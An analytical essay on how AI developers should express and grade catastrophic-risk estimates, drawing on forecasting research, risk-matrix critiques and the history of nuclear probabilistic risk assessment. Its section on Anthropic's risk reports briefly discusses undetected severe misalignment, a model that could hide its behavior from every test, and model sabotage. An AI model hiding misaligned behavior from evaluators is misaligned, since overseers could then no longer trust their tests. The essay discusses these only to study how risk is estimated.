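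People can misjudge a figure even when it is reported accurately. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling a view optimistic. They argue that few people are trained to handle very small or very large probabilities, and that most sort them into rough classes such as "insignificantly small".

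The story also supports using numbers. If Khan had only called the risk "low", the experts might have agreed, and nobody would have noticed that they meant something very different by it than he did.

American intelligence agencies debated whether stated numbers hide uncertainty long before AI developers did. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes the National Intelligence Council's 2007 explanation that it expressed probabilities in words because precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

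### What readers make of "unlikely"

In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told him in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

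Publishing definitions of verbal risk terms doesn't reliably prevent misunderstandings. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a 2009 blog post by eight2late, cites research by Budescu and coauthors in which people differed hugely in how they understood verbal descriptions of uncertainty, even after receiving guidelines on what the terms meant. Official definitions also conflict. On one scale from the National Intelligence Council, "very unlikely" covers probabilities from 15% to 28%. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses a scale adapted from Britain's National Health Service, on which a "very low" frequency is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the bottom of the intelligence range is 1,500 times the top of the health range.

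Vague words also make it harder to identify a bad forecaster. If an analyst has "high confidence" that something will happen and it does, nobody can say whether the analyst did better than a colleague who said 80%, because "high confidence" might mean 70% or 90%. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that most published forecasts use vague expressions of certainty, so researchers must infer the intended probabilities before they can score the forecasts.

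### What coarse classes cost

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information people lose by describing probabilities coarsely. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions concerned events such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date, and everyone answered in percentages. The researchers divided the probability scale into classes and rounded each forecast to the middle of its class. With three equal classes, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. They then recalculated the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure error.

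| Average increase in error after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three classes | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven equal classes | 2% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven classes on the official 2015 scale | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Most forecasters lost very little accuracy with seven classes, so these results support using a few well-defined classes more than they support using exact percentages. But they probably understate how much accuracy is lost with ordinary language, because the calculation assumes that readers know where each class begins and ends, and someone who reads "unlikely" in a report often doesn't.

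The two seven-class scales differ mainly at the extremes. The lowest class on the 2015 scale stops at 5% rather than 14%, and the superforecasters lost much less accuracy on that scale. The extremes matter for AI because most catastrophes a developer has to consider would fall into the lowest class of either scale. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and an analyst rounds it to 7%, the middle of the lowest equal class. The rounding adds only about 0.005 to the expected Brier score, compared with an average score of 0.15 in the tournament, but it overstates the expected harm seventyfold. A scale for AI risk therefore needs many more divisions near zero than an ordinary forecasting scale.

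Most forecasters couldn't have used fine divisions between low probabilities well. When Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal ranges and rounded everyone's forecasts in the lowest range to its midpoint, the median error fell slightly. Only superforecasters consistently lost accuracy from this rounding, with a median loss of 32%. Readers may therefore learn little more from an untested expert's "1%" than from "probably not".

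Geopolitics resembles AI risk in that forecasters in both fields rely on judgment, and people respond to one another in ways that no formula captures. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the same dispute in geopolitics over whether anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. Some skeptics say nobody can, while others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on what one compares it with.

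But the tournament's forecasts looked ahead only 76 days on average, and judges could eventually record what happened. The results should apply fairly well to questions such as how many ransomware attacks companies will report next quarter. They provide almost no evidence about whether anyone can distinguish a 0.1% chance of extinction from a 1% chance, since extinction has no close precedent and forecasters never get to see how such a question turned out.

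### When a grid ranks hazards backwards

Developers can also combine words for likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each pair a rating such as "low" or "high". The EU's Code of Practice gives a risk matrix as one example of a risk estimate.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. As Vatanpour and colleagues explain, even a grid with four cells can get the order wrong. Suppose analysts score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and call scores below 0.5 low and the rest high. Two low scores make a low risk, two high scores a high risk, and one of each a medium risk. A hazard that scores 0.49 on both is low, with an expected loss of 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. A hazard with a frequency of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10 is medium, so a developer who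 followed the grid would deal with it first, though its expected loss is only 0.05.

The errors get worse when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. If both scores are below 0.5, the hazard is rated "low", and their product is always more than 0.125. If one score is above 0.5, the hazard is rated "medium", but the other score is below 0.25 and the product is always less than 0.125. Every "medium" hazard is then a smaller risk than every "low" one, so using the ratings to choose between them is worse than choosing at random. AI risks probably have a similar pattern, with a lot of petty fraud and very few catastrophes.

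It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues placed 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood on a larger grid, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The rating "low" covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the grid ranked none of the actual infections backwards. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented hazards to fill gaps in their data. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

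*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and favors abandoning them for fully quantitative methods. One problem is doing arithmetic with ranks. Suppose each step on two five-point scales stands for a tenfold increase. A hazard ranked 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has the same expected loss as one ranked 3 for both, but multiplying the ranks gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second.

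Replacing the matrix with numbers would fix the arithmetic, but the inputs would still be guesses. An analyst who puts a biological attack in the "unlikely" row is guessing its probability just as much as one who writes 2%. The matrix makes the guess look more modest, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the guess leads to a sensible ranking.

### What "very low" could cover

Anthropic's risk reports show how developers describe risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic explained this phrase as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, which replaces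 one verbal description with another. In 2026, Anthropic used almost the same phrase as the 2025 report for Claude Opus 4.6.

On its own, "not negligible" means only that the risk isn't zero. Nobody is likely to think Anthropic meant the 15% to 28% that "very unlikely" covers on the intelligence scale, but one reader might take "not negligible" to mean 1% and another 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first reader expects 10,000 deaths and the second expects 10. They might also have different periods in mind, such as a year or the whole time the model is in use.

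Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behavior generally and has gone unnoticed. It supports this rating with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker arguments can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. For illustration, suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each argument divides them by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four would fail together, perhaps because a model could hide its behavior from every test, they count as only one argument, and the probability is 25%. The verbal ratings alone don't show which probability is closer to what Anthropic believes. If Anthropic had given numbers, it would have had to choose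 between them, and a reviewer could have asked for its reasons.

Using the same word can also hide a disagreement between a developer and its reviewer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from AI taking over research and development were low for the models Anthropic had in July. The two organizations could have had probabilities in mind that differed by a factor of ten without knowing it. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement was easier to see because a model has either crossed a threshold or it hasn't.

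### What a standard could require

A standard could require a range instead of a single figure, along with the probability that the true value lies within it. Analysts would also have to state what the range leaves out.

It could also limit how many digits an analyst reports. If the range around $413.7 million runs from $40 million to $4 billion, the last three digits are meaningless, and it is more honest to write "hundreds of millions, give or take a factor of ten." The tournament gives some idea of how precise a judgment can be. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. An expert who puts the chance of a successful attack at 37% is probably claiming more precision than the evidence allows.

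For much smaller probabilities, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend bands such as powers of ten, but analysts should round only the final result. Rounding one input to the nearest power of ten can change it by a factor of up to about 3.2. If five inputs are each off by that much in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of about 316.

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller method called NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the figure, what it measures and its range of error. The assessment is a judgment of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree describes how people produced the figure. Analysts can score the pedigree on a short scale, for example by rating the quality of the data and the soundness of the theory.

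The first input in the table below comes from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and the second is the invented example of a $10 billion cyberattack. The assessments are illustrative.

| | AI's effect on a novice's success at a laboratory task | Chance of a $10 billion cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| **Numeral** | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| **Unit** | Times as likely to succeed | Probability per year |
| **Spread** | 0.74 to 2.62 | Perhaps 0.00001 to 0.05 |
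| **Assessment** | Fair for novices using mid-2025 models, poor for others | Speculative |
| **Pedigree** | Randomized trial with 153 people | Judgment that nobody has checked |

A reader who sees only "1.4" and "0.001" might think the second figure is more exact. The table makes that mistake much less likely. A rigor grade would give readers much of the information that the pedigree does, and Jackson and colleagues want analysts to keep similar records for every input. Anyone who reads the whole analysis will learn far more about the uncertainty from these numbers than from the word "low".

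Readers may still take a high rigor grade to mean a low risk. Probability and confidence are separate, since someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But Friedman and colleagues found that many foreign policy analysts seem to treat the two as interchangeable. The US intelligence agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the American election included a scale of probability terms, but its main conclusions gave only levels of confidence.

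### What survives in a headline

Most people will see only one line in a news story, not the table itself, just as many people knew the 1975 American reactor study mainly through its executive summary. A list of assumptions or a pedigree score in an appendix won't help them.

Rounding survives quotation best, because a reporter can't quote digits that the developer never published. A range survives less reliably, since a reporter may quote only the more alarming end and a company only the more comforting one. CBS kept Hubinger's "more than" but left out the decade. A standard could therefore put the period into the unit, so that analysts always write "1% a year" or "10% by 2036". It could also require developers to state the result in a fixed sentence, such as "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, counting only the listed scenarios and based mainly on expert judgment." A developer who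 quoted only the first half would break the rule, though journalists could still do so.

Verbal ratings lose their caveats in the same way. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, Axios's headline, that the company "sees AI risks rising," left out the increased uncertainty behind the change. If Anthropic had published ranges, the headline might have been the same, but readers could have checked whether the whole range had moved or only widened.

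The case for publishing numbers is weakest for a single estimate of total risk built mostly from guesses, because people who quote it will probably leave out all its caveats. For such estimates, a standard could allow developers to publish only a range covering one or more powers of ten. The public would still learn roughly how much risk a developer was accepting, with much less false precision.

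## Were early nuclear risk studies valued for insights or for numbers?

The history of reactor risk studies only partly supports one argument against AI standards. The argument is that the first studies were useful because they revealed where plants were weak, and that their overall risk estimates never deserved much trust. If so, AI developers could build risk models for the insights, and nobody would need to grade the numbers. American regulators did reject the best-known estimate in January 1979, but until then they had made little use of the insights either. The most famous insight also came from the same calculations as that estimate.

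### Twenty years without a usable figure

American officials could estimate the harm a reactor accident might do long before they could estimate its probability. In 1957, a report for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. After polling experts, the AEC estimated the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

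*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1965 attempt to better estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. One contractor estimated that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

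Manufacturers' estimates were no better. When a reactor loses a pump or has another disturbance, control rods should enter the core and stop the chain reaction. General Electric put the odds of a disturbance in which the rods failed at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the AEC, complained of "fake probabilities".

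General Electric already knew how hard it was to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. Its head of statistics at the Hanford weapons reactors in Washington State had proposed doing so there in 1953, but within eight months the company realized it couldn't, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both statistics and the reactors.

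People had good reason to doubt that anyone could quantify the risk of a reactor accident. In 1973, a task force under Malcolm Ernst reviewed how the Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors. According to B. John Garrick, an engineer whose consulting firm later did some 40 nuclear probabilistic risk assessments, the task force concluded that reactors were too complex for anyone to produce a quantified risk assessment. This resembles the claim that it is too early to estimate AI risk.

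### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had already begun such an assessment. In 1972 it hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). More than 50 people worked on it. They built event trees and fault trees for two reactors and extended the results to a hundred reactors. A draft came out in 1974, and the NRC, which had by then replaced the AEC as regulator, published the final version in October 1975.

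Several of the AEC's leaders wanted the study mainly to reassure the public. They expected it to confirm that a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of that size in May 1973, before the team had done much work on fault trees. The draft put the probability at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times higher.

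The sources of the risk were also a surprise. Engineers had designed emergency cooling systems around the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team attributed more of the risk to small leaks, human error, common-cause failures and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down).

Few readers got as far as these findings. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, had asked for a section comparing reactor accidents with familiar dangers such as car and airplane crashes. That section became the executive summary. Wellock notes that critics attacked it for comparing well-measured risks with Rasmussen's highly uncertain estimates.

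### What the Lewis review found

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven specialists, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Some of them had criticized it and others had defended it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues judged the method of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

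Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which made reactors look safer than they were, but had given little credit to operators who improvise in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous. The reviewers were sure, however, that the error bounds were too narrow. Rasmussen's team claimed that its result was right to within a factor of 5. The reviewers thought the true factor was larger, but they could not say how large.

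One calculation in the study shows how the bounds came to be so narrow. The team wanted the probability that three neighboring control rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a trillion. As an upper bound, the team assumed that whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that all of them do, which gives 1 in a million. These bounds are a million times apart. The team then took the square root of their product:

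√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion.

An ordinary average of the two bounds would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. Nothing about control rods justified choosing one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had made from experience. In 659 reactor-years, a test had found one shutdown system inoperable, at a reactor in Germany. If plants test their systems monthly, such a fault goes undetected for about two weeks on average. A shutdown system is then inoperable for 1/659 × 2/52 of the time, or about 6 parts in 100,000. This estimate was four to five times the study's figure and rested on a single failure, though one that had actually occurred.

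In another case, the calculation obscured the cause of a failure. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that engineers had regarded as independent. The last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team calculated how likely the valves were to have failed sooner, when the reactor needed them more. They treated the failure as random, with an average time of five and a half hours, and got 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. But the valves had failed because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which had run out. The reviewers remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of gas has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next one. Finding out why the valves had failed was more informative than calculating the 63%, which makes this case the review's best support for valuing insights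 over numbers.

The reviewers also called the study inscrutable. They said calculations were hard to trace through its appendices, which had made outside review very difficult. They thought the executive summary described the study poorly. It played down the uncertainty, and its charts showed only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer. Critics had repeatedly asked the team to label the deaths in the charts "early fatalities", but the team had not.

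Lewis and colleagues wrote that some people may have used the study "prematurely" as an estimate of the absolute risk of reactor accidents, without appreciating how uncertain it was. They were objecting to basing decisions on the total, and did not extend that objection to making estimates. Where data were poor, they advised analysts to map the accident sequences anyway and to state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable".

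This advice allows a good deal of quantification. The reviewers accepted bounding estimates but said the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful, which the 1 in a trillion was not. They also considered expert judgment necessary and appropriate, as long as analysts labeled it and explained where it might fail. They worried most about judgments of events that no expert had seen, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around a reactor's core.

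### What the NRC decided in January 1979

The NRC accepted these findings. In letters dated January 18, its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. The commissioners also no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. In a 1975 press release, the NRC had told people living near a nuclear plant that their chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion a year.

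The commissioners gave their staff new rules at the same time:

| Use of risk estimates | Rule |
|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other dangers | Staff could cite the study's overall results only if they also pointed out the wide uncertainty |
| Ranking accident sequences or plant features | Allowed where the cases were similar enough for the comparison to survive poor data |
| Stating how often a subsystem fails | Allowed only with adequate data, and with either quantified uncertainties or a conservative analysis |
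| Using the study's event probabilities in a regulatory decision | Never as the principal basis, but staff could use them to compare designs or requirements if they took account of the Lewis criticisms |
| Using the study's model of accident consequences to license a site | Not as the basis for a decision until analysts had refined and tested the model |

These rules were narrower than the ban on totals that people sometimes remember. The rule about the principal basis for a decision applied to the probabilities in one discredited study, and the demand for adequate data applied to subsystems. In the same statement, the commissioners supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking".

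The NRC had made little use of the study's insights either. Lewis and colleagues complained that the agency's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the finding about transients, small leaks and human error. After the review, the commissioners asked their staff where they had relied on the study. The staff produced a long list of citations but concluded that, with one or two exceptions, nothing in the study had played a substantive part in any decision. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document*, published in 1984, treats this answer as an example of a "siege mentality" and points out that the study had helped to set the 10-mile and 50-mile emergency planning zones. Officials in early 1979 were therefore playing down the study's insights as well as its numbers.

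### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the statement, on March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open, and coolant leaked out. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had ranked above the large pipe break. Garrick goes further, saying the study had identified this sequence, although for a different reactor and with a different outcome.

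The accident changed many minds about the ranking, but it was weaker evidence about the total. At one core melt per 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in about 700 reactor-years is around 4%, and at five times that rate it is about 19%. The accident therefore suggested, but did not prove, that the estimate was too low.

Afterwards, the NRC used PRA on problems it considered urgent, such as the reliability of auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply water when the main pumps stop. Analysts found that some plants lacked a backup that could run without the usual electricity supply, though everyone had believed they had one. They also found that the chance of a system being unavailable when needed varied by a factor of about 100 between plants, even though all of them met the regulations.

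### Whether the insights needed the numbers

An engineer can find a missing backup by following the wiring, without estimating any probabilities, though drawing a fault tree probably helps. Nobody could have discovered the hundredfold difference between plants by following the wiring, because it is a difference between estimates.

The famous insight about small leaks also depended on estimates. General Electric had already warned the AEC in the 1960s that its list of design accidents left out small mishaps that could lead to serious ones. But this was one concern among many, and a list of possible accidents doesn't show which ones deserve the most attention. Rasmussen's team ranked small leaks near the top by estimating how often each accident sequence would occur.

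However, an error that makes the total wrong can leave the ranking right. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, a small leak occurs once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 in either case. Small leaks then melt the core once in 100,000 years and large breaks once in a million. If emergency cooling actually fails 1 time in 10, the estimated total is ten times too low, but small leaks still cause ten times as many meltdowns as large breaks, because the error changes both estimates by the same factor.

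An error that affects only one sequence doesn't cancel out when sequences are compared. If large pipes really break once in 500 years, they cause core melts twice as often as small leaks do, and the original ranking is wrong. Because of such errors, insights are not automatically more reliable than totals, and the NRC allowed rankings only where the cases were similar enough.

One of the study's insights seems to have been wrong for this reason. Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk. They assumed that an earthquake would have to knock out at least two safety systems, left out a factor for the number of possible pairs, and estimated the chance of a joint failure with the same square-root method they had used for control rods. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, and had similar doubts about fires. By 1984, the NRC reported that earthquakes, fires and floods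 seemed to play an important role in plant risk, though this varied greatly between plants. Anyone who had discarded the study's numbers but accepted its insights would still have made this mistake.

The size of the total was also an insight. Wellock argues that the estimate of one in 17,000 ended regulators' fixation on one in a million. The 1984 document lists among the main lessons of PRA that core melts are more likely than people had thought before the study, and that most would probably not release much radioactivity beyond the plant. The total didn't have to be accurate to show that core melts were more likely than the AEC had assumed. Even if it had been ten times too high, they would still have been about six times as likely.

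### What later studies taught

By 1984, utilities had paid for about ten full PRAs, which traced accidents through to their effects on the public, and the NRC had sponsored others. The reference document compiled their findings. Malcolm Ernst, then deputy director of the NRC division that produced it, signed the acknowledgments. He was apparently the same man who had led the skeptical task force in 1973.

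The studies showed that the accidents that contribute most to core melts are not necessarily those that contribute most to public harm, because harm also depends on when the containment building fails. The most important accident sequences also differed from plant to plant, so a ranking from one plant could mislead the owners of another. The Reactor Safety Study had covered only two plants, and Lewis and colleagues had already criticized it for extending its results to a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

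The totals were still rough, with estimates of how often a core would melt ranging from about once in 100,000 years to once in 1,000 years. The NRC would not have been surprised if two analysts using the same data and assumptions differed by a factor of 3 or more. It advised giving more weight to "qualitative and relative insights" than to precise magnitudes, and it thought PRA was poorly suited to any safety goal that required strict numerical compliance.

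That is close to the objection's historical claim, and it is fair to quote it in support. But the NRC was advising people how to weigh the numbers, not suggesting they do without them. It also found partial ways to check them. Nobody could directly validate an estimate of one core melt in 10,000 years, but analysts could examine precursors, which are incidents in which some of the steps toward a core melt had occurred. Early results from that work agreed with the PRAs to within about a factor of ten.

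Absolute risk also played a part in some large decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned the NRC to shut down two reactors at Indian Point, near New York City. The owners responded with a full PRA, as did the owners of the Zion plant near Chicago. According to Garrick, who directed both studies, the results were accepted at the hearings as grounds for letting the plants run without expensive additions, such as a filtered vent for the containment building. The studies found that these additions would hardly reduce the risk and that several cheap changes would reduce it more. Comparing the changes was a matter of relative risk, but the decision to let the plants keep running must have depended partly on how large the risk was. Garrick isn't neutral, since his firm did the studies, but his account shows that such figures were back in use soon after 1979.

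### What carries over to AI

Rasmussen's team had advantages that AI analysts lack. It had failure records for pumps, valves and switches from reactors and other industries. It could also work from the plans of a plant that would change little for decades. An AI model has no such plan, and its developer may replace it within months. A finding about which step of an attack is hardest for novices may therefore be out of date by the next release.

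Even with these advantages, the nuclear analysts found it hard to validate whole studies. Rasmussen's team reported that fault trees had predicted 50 observed failure rates to within a factor of 4. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that these successes involved simple devices such as meters and switches, where the result depended on one component whose failure rate was already known. AI analysts could make the same mistake if they tested single steps of a risk model in the laboratory and claimed that the results supported its estimate of total risk.

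AI misuse also resembles sabotage more than equipment failure. The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues approved of the omission. The NRC took the same view in 1984, but added that PRA methods could still show which areas of a plant most needed protection. Common cybercrime happens often enough for analysts to count. But for a biological attack or a state's attack on a power grid, the nuclear precedent favors mapping the attack routes and weak points and giving no frequency, or only a bound.

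The rule about similar cases applies well to AI. A developer who compares two filters within one model of cyberattacks assumes the same number of attackers and the same damage for both, so errors in those inputs cancel. Almost no errors cancel if the developer compares cyberattacks with biological attacks. Koessler and colleagues hoped that a common unit such as expected deaths would let companies make that comparison, but under the NRC's 1979 rules the comparison would have been among the least trustworthy uses of a risk model.

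AI developers could also study precursors, such as cases in which an attacker beat two of a system's three safeguards, and compare their frequency with the risk model's prediction. This wouldn't validate the model's estimate of how often a catastrophe would occur, but it could show, before all three safeguards fail at once, that the model was wrong to assume they fail independently.

Critics can also point out that American engineers had been performing these studies for a generation before they had a standard for grading them, in 2002. But an early standard could have required better practice on much of what Lewis and colleagues criticized in 1978, without setting any limit on the total risk. The Reactor Safety Study didn't label its judgments, dropped some uncertainties partway through the calculation and was almost impossible to trace. None of these faults was due to a lack of accident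 data.

The total of one in 17,000 was useful partly because AEC officials had been saying one in a million, so everyone could see that they had been wrong. A rough estimate could also show that an AI developer was wrong, but only if the developer had first stated the figure it expected. Almost any result will seem consistent with a risk described only as "very low".

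## Does grading make expert judgment more disciplined?

Supporters of graded standards can accept that AI risk estimates rest largely on expert judgment. They argue that a standard would make analysts write down their judgments and show what supports them, so that others could find the weak ones. The American nuclear standard is a good test of this argument. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published it in April 2002, 27 years after the Reactor Safety Study, and the engineers who drafted it heard many of the objections that critics now raise about AI.

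### Too many rules, then too few

ASME released its first public draft in 1999 and received well over 2,000 comments. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000) is the transcript of a meeting at which the drafters described these comments to a panel of experts that advises the NRC. Many readers found the draft too prescriptive for the wide variety of plant studies and decisions, and one counted how often the word "shall" appeared.

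The NRC's advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had liked the draft better. Their letter of March 1999, *Proposed ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, explained why such a standard is hard to write. Prescribing too much can hold back better methods, but merely listing every method in use makes them all look equally credible. The advisers thought ASME was wise to mostly state what analysts must do and let them choose how. But they warned that an analyst could therefore meet every requirement and still produce a poor study, so other specialists would have to review the work.

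The part on expert judgment was an exception. It was the first attempt to discipline such judgment, and the advisers criticized it at length. It favored one approach and left out much that mattered. Analysts had to decide how important a question was before choosing how carefully to consult experts, but the guidance was so vague that they could have called every question trivial or every question vital. It also gave no rule for combining the experts' answers, which the advisers considered a crucial step. If three experts put a probability at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7% and the median is 1%, so a team that chose its method after seeing the answers could report either figure.

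The next public draft, in June 2000, introduced three categories, each for a different kind of decision. Category I was for decisions that engineers would normally make by traditional analysis, with the PRA adding some insight. Category II was for decisions that drew on both, and Category III was for decisions that would depend mainly on the PRA's figures. The requirements rose with the category, from knowing where the uncertainty came from in Category I to quantifying all of it in Category III.

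In July the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave this version a qualified welcome in another letter, *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant* (2000). The advisers expected the standard to give engineers a common language and help the NRC's staff find the weak elements of a study. But studies of widely differing quality could meet the standard, so meeting it was not a reason to accept a study. They thought nobody could define a study's quality without knowing what decision it would support. For instance, a study that ignores whether operators can recover from a failure is no worse for a decision that doesn't depend on recovery. They wanted ASME to delete the section that matched categories to regulatory decisions, because it could mislead people about what the NRC would accept.

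The NRC's own staff were much harsher. They sent ASME about 70 pages of comments in August and explained them in October at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000). They concluded that the draft was "not a standard that addresses PRA quality" and was difficult to use for finding a study's strengths and weaknesses. Analysts could substitute an analysis that the draft did not describe and still say they had met the standard. ASME had also dropped an earlier requirement that analysts estimate equipment reliability from the plant's own records. The instructions for peer reviewers seemed to describe a check of the arithmetic, but the staff wanted reviewers to judge whether the assumptions were reasonable.

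Within a month, two groups of specialists had read the same draft and disagreed about whether it would serve its main purpose of helping people find weaknesses. Both groups supported having a standard. The staff thought most of the detailed requirements addressed the right issues but were badly organized.

### Why keep a low grade?

George Apostolakis, the committee's vice chairman, doubted in October that the lower grades should exist. He criticized both ASME's draft and the nuclear industry's peer review guide, which used grades from 1 to 4. As he read the guide, a study could get a low grade without covering common-cause failures or the timing of events.

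Apostolakis cited a study that Karl Fleming, one of ASME's drafters, had managed years before. In the study's most important accident scenario, the plant lost outside power, all its emergency diesel generators failed, and power did not return before the reactor's core was uncovered. Generators seldom all fail together unless something links them, and whether the core is uncovered depends on how soon power returns. An analyst who did only what the low grades required would have missed this scenario.

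Fleming blamed poor wording and said that reviewers would give no more than grade 1 to a study that omitted common-cause failures. The committee's chairman, Dana Powers, replied that in that case the guide was hard to understand, because "a blank no longer means a blank".

Another adviser, Mario Bonaca, had raised a related worry in June. PRAs kept revealing connections between systems that electrical and mechanical engineers hadn't imagined. An analyst who decides at the start that a narrow model is good enough may leave out such a connection. Bonaca said that a study with nothing above Category I would be "a dog". Fleming doubted that any such study existed, since most were strong in some parts and weak in others.

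Thomas Kress, also an adviser, pointed out a circularity. The quality of study a decision needs depends partly on how high the plant's risk already is, but engineers need a very good study to determine that risk. Apostolakis thought this too purist, because some newer plants had estimates of around one core melt in a million years, and even if the true figure were ten times higher, the risk would still be low.

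That answer is harder to give for AI. In the ransomware model, for instance, the human and simulated experts' estimates may have differed more than tenfold. A developer who chooses a low grade because the risk looks small is relying on the estimate whose quality is in doubt. Ray Schneider, a Westinghouse engineer, suggested a better defense of Category I at the June meeting. A rough estimate can support a decision if the analyst has deliberately erred on the high side. Such a bounding estimate works for AI wherever a developer can find a usable upper bound.

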